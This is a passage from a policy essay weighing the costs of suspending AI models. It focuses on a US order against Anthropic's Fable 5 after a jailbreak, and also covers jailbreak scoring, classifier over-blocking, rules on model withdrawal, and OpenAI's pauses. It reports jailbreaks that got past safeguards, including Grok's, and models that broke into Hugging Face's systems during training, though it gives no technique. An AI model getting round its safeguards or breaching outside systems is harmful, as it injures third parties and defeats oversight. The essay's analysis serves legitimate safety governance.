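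In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm whether Jassy had contacted the White House. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He also said the order had not needed review by other departments.

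Officials could have made the stronger argument that wrongly suspending the model would be easier to reverse than wrongly leaving it available. If the order was a mistake, the government could restore access within a few weeks, as it did. But if attackers used Fable 5 to find serious flaws in other people's software, they would still know about those flaws after it was switched off. Officials also acted in the first week, before many people had come to rely on the model.

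However, the government never published the evidence outsiders would need to judge that argument. Its letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order, a comparison with other models, and the criteria for lifting the order. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. Five weeks later Rasser said it was still unclear what the technical details were and whether anyone independent had checked them.

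According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that had alarmed officials. But their judgement, too, has reached the public only through Anthropic.

### Security researchers and lawyers

Nearly 150 security specialists signed *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), which Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised within two days of the order. They wrote that Amazon's researchers had mainly checked whether pieces of code were insecure, which any model must be able to do to write secure code. They also said other models could reproduce the results.

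Most of the signatories were relying on others' accounts of the finding. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, had seen a copy and also concluded that it involved ordinary defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Her opinion carries more weight than Anthropic's, though not all the outside reviewers were independent. Axios reports that Anthropic had brought in a well-known security researcher to help assess Amazon's concerns.

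The signatories complained that the order had taken "the best models" away from defenders, but also wrote that these models were not uniquely good at finding flaws. The better the remaining models are, the less the suspension hindered attackers or hurt defenders. The two claims can both be true if defenders have fewer substitutes than attackers. SC Media points out that company policies restrict defenders but not attackers. For example, a bank's security team may be unable to send its code to a Chinese model, while a criminal can use any model that works.

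Lawyers doubted that the government had the power to issue the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. He did not name any military use. It is also unclear whether someone who gets an answer from a model on an American computer has received an export, because the model itself stays on that computer.

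In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the order's legal basis plausible but unsettled. He thinks export law fits a model's weights much better than it fits access to a running model. But a control on the weights would have had little effect on customers, and could have shut out some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

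### What users lost

Fable 5's users could still use Opus 4.8, so they lost only the difference between the two models. Anthropic objected that the government had recalled a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure measures how widely the model was available, not how much worse off people were without it, which nobody appears to have estimated. The loss was considerable for a programmer with a problem that only Fable 5 could solve, but users who wanted a recipe could get one just as well from Opus 4.8.

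Approved American organisations went two weeks without Mythos 5, and Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer. If they had no other way to find the flaws Mythos 5 would have found, they repaired them about two weeks late, which gave attackers more time to find them first. The loss may have been smaller for organisations that already had Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had supplied to selected partners in April. Anthropic said the order left its other models available, but did not mention Mythos Preview by name.

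The order also broke software that called Fable 5 automatically. Willison's script received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, so programs with no fallback would have failed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search for every tool that might call either model, including tools that automatically adopt the newest model (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). It added that some companies would have to check their contracts and data rules before sending the work elsewhere.

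These transition costs were probably small for most companies, because anyone using Fable 5 on 12 June had been managing without it on 8 June. According to Rasser, Legion told the court that losing the model was eroding its viability as a business. Legion had an incentive to overstate the harm because it was trying to win a lawsuit, and it had used the model for at most three days, though it may have made plans based on what Fable 5 could do. The same order could have been far more disruptive a year after launch.

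The largest cost may be that customers now know an American model can become unavailable on a Friday evening. Lawfare describes a worldwide loss of trust that will be hard to repair, and reports that the Japanese developer Sakana advertised its own model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". This advertising shows that a competitor saw an opportunity, but it isn't evidence that customers switched.

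This problem differs from the loss of confidence after a vaccine pause because customers were worried about the government, not about Fable 5 hurting them. Better safeguards will therefore not reassure them. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary saying in September, "We trust Anthropic", which may reassure Anthropic's customers for a while, but a clear rule about when he would intervene again would help more.

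### What the suspension prevented

Attackers who lose access to a dangerous AI model can also switch to the next-best one, so the relevant harm from Fable 5 is the additional harm they could do with it compared with the models still available. With a vaccine, by contrast, regulators compare the injuries it causes with no injuries.

Everyone agreed that the jailbreak existed. If Anthropic's tests are right and people could use it only for the kind of work in Amazon's report, the jailbreak added almost no harm and the suspension achieved almost nothing. If the jailbreak was a sign that attackers would soon reach Mythos's full abilities, the added harm could have been enormous. The decision depended on how likely the second possibility was, which Anthropic's tests do not measure.

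Suppose, purely for illustration, that Fable 5 was worth $10 million a day more to its users than Opus 4.8, and that switching away and back cost them another $20 million. The 18-day suspension would then have cost $200 million. If there was a 1% chance that attackers would otherwise have broken through in that time, the suspension was worthwhile only if they would have done more than $20 billion of extra damage. With a 10% chance, the threshold would be $2 billion. Rasser proposes that a public agency check such claims in a 72-hour emergency review. On the same assumptions, a three-day pause would have cost $50 million.

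| Effect of the suspension | Public evidence | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users do without a better model | Opus 4.8 stayed available | No |
| Defenders find flaws later | Two weeks or more without Mythos 5 | No |
| Software breaks | Error messages, one customer's claim in court | No |
| Customers trust American suppliers less | Competitors' advertising, commentators' opinions | No |
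| Attackers lose a tool | Weaker models could do what Amazon reported | Only in part, and only by Anthropic |

The government deserves some credit for the repair, because Amodei had reportedly declined to make one until the order forced him to. But Anthropic could have worked on it while Fable 5 stayed on sale. The suspension itself could prevent only attacks that would have happened before the repair was ready.

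### The price of the repair

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers judged dangerous. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which is more than Anthropic claimed.

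Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic concedes that the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but has not said how much more often. The 99% figure alone is not enough to judge the trade-off, because a classifier that blocked every request would score 100%.

Even a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose that 100 in every million coding requests are attempts to use the technique, and that the classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of everything else. It would block 99 attempts and about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 harmless requests for every attempt.

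Anthropic accepts some of these errors on purpose. It sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, so that a slightly disguised dangerous request is less likely to get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic later explained which requests it means to block:

- It always tries to block work that mainly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware.
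- It blocks riskier professional work, such as testing a company's defences by attacking them, until it has better ways to identify trustworthy users.
- It allows much lower-risk security work but still blocks a large fraction of it.
- It does not mean to block debugging or the repair of known flaws, but sometimes does.

The classifier is therefore a partial withdrawal with no set end date. Fable 5 is back, but its users still get Opus 4.8 for some tasks. If the new classifier diverts an extra 5% of ordinary requests, users lose as much in 360 days as they lost in the 18-day suspension. At 1%, it would take almost five years, and a newer model will probably have replaced Fable 5 by then. So the suspension was probably the greater loss for most people, but a programmer whose work often looks like hacking could lose more from the classifier.

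Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it had become worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that they found it more restrictive on coding tasks and that it blocked basic biology questions. The new cybersecurity classifier targets a technique for finding software flaws, so it could explain the coding restrictions but not the blocked biology questions. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

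### Scoring the next jailbreak

Had the two sides agreed beforehand on what counts as a serious jailbreak, they could at least have argued about the same thing. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares it to the system that security teams already use to rate flaws in ordinary software. It has four criteria:

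- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Assessors add up the scores and convert the total into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. They may raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak 0.

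Going by Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's finding would presumably score 0, since weaker models could do the same things. Comparing a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have is the right principle, but the score then depends on which tools are chosen, and under this draft a developer could choose them for its own product. The standard also shifts as new models are released. If each model is only slightly better than the last, each jailbreak may score low even as attackers' tools become much more dangerous over several years.

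CNAS proposed a rival scale for rating jailbreaks a few days before Anthropic announced its own. Both scales rate how broad a jailbreak is, how dangerous the results are and how easily others could copy it, but CNAS's also rates whether the jailbreak still works in long tasks that a model carries out by itself. CNAS also proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. Those tests would have settled the main factual dispute about Fable 5 without relying on Anthropic or Amazon.

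Anthropic published its draft scale in early July and invited researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a new programme. In November 2026 its website still described the scale as an early draft.

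## How AI developers and laws count the cost of a stop

A jailbreak score measures how dangerous an attack is, but not what users would lose if the developer switched the model off. Researchers were writing about that loss by 2023, but most rules that companies and governments have adopted since then do not require anyone to estimate it.

### An early plan for withdrawing models

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed that AI developers prepare to restrict models after release, much as companies prepare for cyberattacks. They list five kinds of response:

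- blocking particular users, or admitting only approved ones
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing or weakening features, for instance by filtering out dangerous answers
- banning high-stakes uses
- shutting the model down.

A developer can limit use of a model while exempting essential users. In one hypothetical case, a group uses AI agents to destabilise a small country's government. The developer limits the number of requests per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. In another, attackers keep getting past a model's filters. The developer considers keeping approved customers connected but shuts the model down completely, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Exempting essential users therefore works only if their security is good.

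O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become more reluctant to shut down their models as more people used them. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had built anything on them. Shutting down an established model could break customers' software, drive customers to rivals and violate contracts that promise uninterrupted service. In some industries, people could die. A cautious company might also lose business to a less cautious one whose model had the same problem.

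The paper recommends contracts that allow withdrawals, fallback systems for customers, and early warning for customers whose failure would endanger people. It also suggests that developers could pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, so that no company bears the whole loss of withdrawing its model. Pooling would remove one bad reason for delay, but it would help users only if the pool compensated them too. The paper lists how much harm a withdrawal would do, and to whom, among its questions for future research.

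SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to promptly shut down every copy they controlled. Under one clause, developers would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The clause covered only this kind of loss and did not specify how much disruption would justify leaving a dangerous model running.

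### The rules now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025, has a similar scope. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act.

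| Document | What triggers a stop | Must anyone weigh users' losses? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Mostly Anthropic's judgement; a firm promise to delay only when it leads its rivals | It must weigh benefits against risks, by no set method | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's framework | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" ability without adequate safeguards | No specific duty | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
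| Google DeepMind's framework | A model reaches a critical ability without an adequate safety case | No specific duty | An internal governance body |
| EU AI Act | The Commission finds a stop "necessary and appropriate" | Only through the EU's general duty to act proportionately | The European Commission |
| EU code of practice | The developer finds a systemic risk unacceptable | No specific duty | The developer, supervised by the Commission's AI Office |

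Anthropic has the most explicit duty to consider benefits. Every three to six months it must publish a report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It may sometimes argue that a high risk is tolerable partly because rivals' models are risky too, but it must then also analyse any benefits of keeping its existing models available or of developing better ones. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. The analysis of benefits comes close to estimating *B* − *A*, the benefit of a product over the next-best alternative, but the policy has no equivalent of *S*, the harm done by switching.

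An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", committed the company to replacing a released model with a less capable one if it could not make the model safe enough. The current commitment is much narrower. Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that can replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing. None of the policy's four danger thresholds specifically concerns cyberattacks, which were the reason for the government's order against Fable 5. But Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

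Anthropic's reason for the change is that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. The same reasoning applies to a withdrawal, since users who lose a fairly safe model may turn to a more dangerous one. But every developer can make this argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI has a similar provision that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise.

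### What the company policies leave open

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as pausing, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without a defined limit, outsiders cannot tell when a company ought to stop.

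The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and scores what companies have written rather than what they do. Its four headings are identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. None of these covers the harm a stop can do, so a company could presumably improve its score a great deal without learning anything about its users' losses.

Vague promises may also be safer for the companies, because a company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published policy.

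### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine one that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, withdrawing an AI system stops further supply, while recalling it also takes it away from those who already have it or disables it for them. The difference matters little for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, since switching it off does both.

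The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it acts, and can accept a binding promise to fix the problem instead. In that dialogue, the developer could explain what customers would lose. Anthropic had little chance to do so with the American order in June, which took effect the day it arrived. But the dialogue is optional, and no one represents users in it. A developer has good reason to exaggerate users' losses, as Vioxx's maker had, and the Commission has no duty to make its own estimate.

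Under the code of practice, the developer is the first to decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. It writes its own criteria, which the AI Office can question. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and must not proceed until the risk is acceptable.

### Finding out by releasing

All these rules depend on somebody recognising a danger, but some dangers appear only after many people have used a product. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that this can be a reason to release AI sooner. If use reveals the harm and people can then stop using the product, they learn something from an early release that they would not learn by waiting.

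His model has two periods. In each, a product does *b* of good and, if the danger is real, a larger amount *d* of harm. The more people use the product in the first period, the more likely a regulator is to discover a real danger before the second, and discovery is certain if everybody uses it.

In the earlier example, a product prevents 40 deaths a month per million users and causes 100 if the danger is real. This calculation leaves out the alternative and the burden of switching for now, and assumes a 50% chance that the danger is real. In the first month, releasing the product prevents 40 deaths and causes 50 on average, a net loss of 10 lives. The regulator then knows whether the danger is real. If the product is safe, it saves 40 lives in the second month, and if it is dangerous, the regulator stops it. The second month therefore saves 20 lives on average, so release saves a net 10 over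 the two months.

If both months count equally, full release is worthwhile when the probability of danger, *p*, satisfies

*p* < 2*b* / (*d* + *b*),

which is 57% here. Without the learning, the limit would be 40%. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in his own proof require a plus. With a minus, the limit here would be 133%, which would mean releasing a product already known to do more harm than good.)

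The answer changes if people who start using the product cannot stop. With Gans's assumptions and the same figures, the best first-month release is:

| Chance that the danger is real | If use can stop | If use cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Everyone | 78% of users |
| 42% | Everyone | 46% of users |
| 50% | Everyone | Nobody |
| 60% | Nobody | Nobody |

The 42% row is a good argument for a limited release. The product does slightly more harm than good on average, but testing it on fewer than half the users is still worthwhile because most of them will benefit in the second month if no harm appears.

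Gans contrasts his argument with one by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who assume that regulators learn about harms over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If so, regulators learn nothing extra from its release, and waiting is better when adoption is hard to reverse. AI developers learn both from tests before release and from public use. Testers can find some dangerous abilities in a laboratory, but they can hardly learn how a million teenagers will respond to a chatbot that way.

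### How reversible is an AI model?

Reliance weakens Gans's argument. In the 50% example, the regulator has to reverse the release half the time. If each reversal loses more than 20 lives, the losses outweigh the average gain of 10. After one month's use, the loss might be only 5, but companies that have spent a year building on a model will find it much harder to stop using it. Reliance also has more time to grow when a harm takes longer to discover.

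Use may not reveal the danger, either. Suppose a month of full use has only a 50% chance of exposing a real danger. The release then loses 5 lives on average instead of saving 10. If a chatbot slightly worsened many users' depression, the harm could be as hard to detect as the heart attacks caused by the painkiller Vioxx.

Publishing a model's weights is almost impossible to reverse, because anyone can copy them and run the model without the developer's permission. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan because the restrictions they propose would be largely unenforceable, and a recall by the European Commission would face the same difficulty. A developer who holds back the weights can still publish them later, which is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. On the other hand, nobody can wrongly take a downloaded model away from its users. People attached to GPT-4o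 would still have it if OpenAI had published its weights.

Gans's argument is therefore strongest for a model that runs on the developer's computers, has few users who depend on it, and is well monitored. Even then, switching the model off cannot undo what users have already done with it. He mainly considers harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and ordinary cyberattacks, not catastrophes. He also recommends funding several kinds of AI design, so that people have an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful.

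### The case for suspending Grok

In Gans's calculation, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. Branch rejects this for some harms in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*. In early 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were generating sexualised images of women and children without consent, and regulators in several countries were investigating. Branch, who works for the campaign group Public Citizen, argued that US federal agencies should suspend their own use of Grok until a full safety review was complete.

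Branch argues that suspending an AI system is an ordinary precaution that implies no final judgement, and that federal guidance already requires agencies to stop using a system when they cannot adequately reduce its risks. The failure was foreseeable, since more than thirty organisations had warned the White House about Grok months earlier. xAI announced new safeguards, but independent tests still found ways around them. The Defense Department was meanwhile planning to bring Grok into its networks, which would make it harder to withdraw later.

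Branch considers it irrelevant whether Grok has "redeeming features" or whether other models have faults. That is sensible when the issue is making sexual images of children, which no benefit to an office worker could justify. But the agencies were not using Grok for that, and suspending their use would not have stopped the public from making such images on xAI's website. The suspension could have protected victims only indirectly, by putting pressure on xAI or by showing other companies that the government enforces its standards. Blocking image generation for everyone would have protected them more directly.

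Branch's better argument is that if a company repeatedly fails to control one dangerous feature, it may also be failing to control others, including some that matter on military networks. That loss of trust can justify stopping the whole product while someone checks. California used similar reasoning when it suspended Cruise's driverless taxis after concluding that the company had misrepresented safety information.

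An agency could weigh every harm against the cost of a pause and still reach Branch's conclusion. Other companies' models could do most of the same office work, so *B* − *A* was probably small, and suspending Grok early would have kept *S* small too. Even a modest chance of serious failure would then justify a pause. Branch doesn't estimate what the agencies would have lost. His view doesn't require an estimate, but he would need one to answer an official who said that some agency could not do its work without Grok.

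Applying an absolute rule too widely is also dangerous. With enough effort, users can probably get almost any capable model to produce something terrible. If that possibility were enough to justify a suspension, governments would have to suspend every model, which is the objection Anthropic raised to the Fable 5 order. Branch's case depends on how easily people could misuse Grok and how long its maker had known, which are matters of degree even if nobody should trade the harm itself against convenience.

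### Pauses before the public has the product

In 2026, OpenAI paused several pieces of work without taking anything away from the public. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also paused much of its work on Astra, an unreleased model, until that work could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company did this because its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because early tests suggested that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

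In September OpenAI went further and paused training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools, such as software for browsing the web. The same month it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

Holding back an unreleased model causes no transition cost, but the forgone benefit may be as large as in a withdrawal. In the illustration for Fable 5, an 18-day suspension cost users $180 million in lost benefit and $20 million in switching. Holding back an equally useful new model for 18 days would avoid only the $20 million, and users would still lose the $180 million in benefit. However, nobody knows how useful an unreleased model would have been, and people who have never used it are unlikely to protest the way GPT-4o's users successfully did in August 2025. A company deciding whether to release a model therefore hears less about what users would lose if it held the model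 back, although its own lost sales give it a strong reason to go ahead.

The case for stopping can also be stronger before release. A model in training does the public little good, but it can already harm outsiders, as Hugging Face found. The main benefit of continuing is getting the finished product sooner. If a two-week pause delays the product by two weeks, future users lose two weeks of its advantage over whatever they have now. In exchange, the pause reduces a risk to people who never agreed to take part in the company's experiments.

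Pausing tests has a drawback, because developers use tests to find out whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training. That made sense if the tests themselves could let a model attack somebody, but it also delayed some of the evidence the company needed before resuming. Testing models without tools could continue, though it reveals less about what they will do with tools.

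Resuming training more safely also slows it down. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI now requires closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing needed. On the same computers, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks. That delay is as long as OpenAI's two-week pause in August, and every later run would be delayed too. The monitoring could still save time overall if it catches a model before it breaks out and so prevents another pause.
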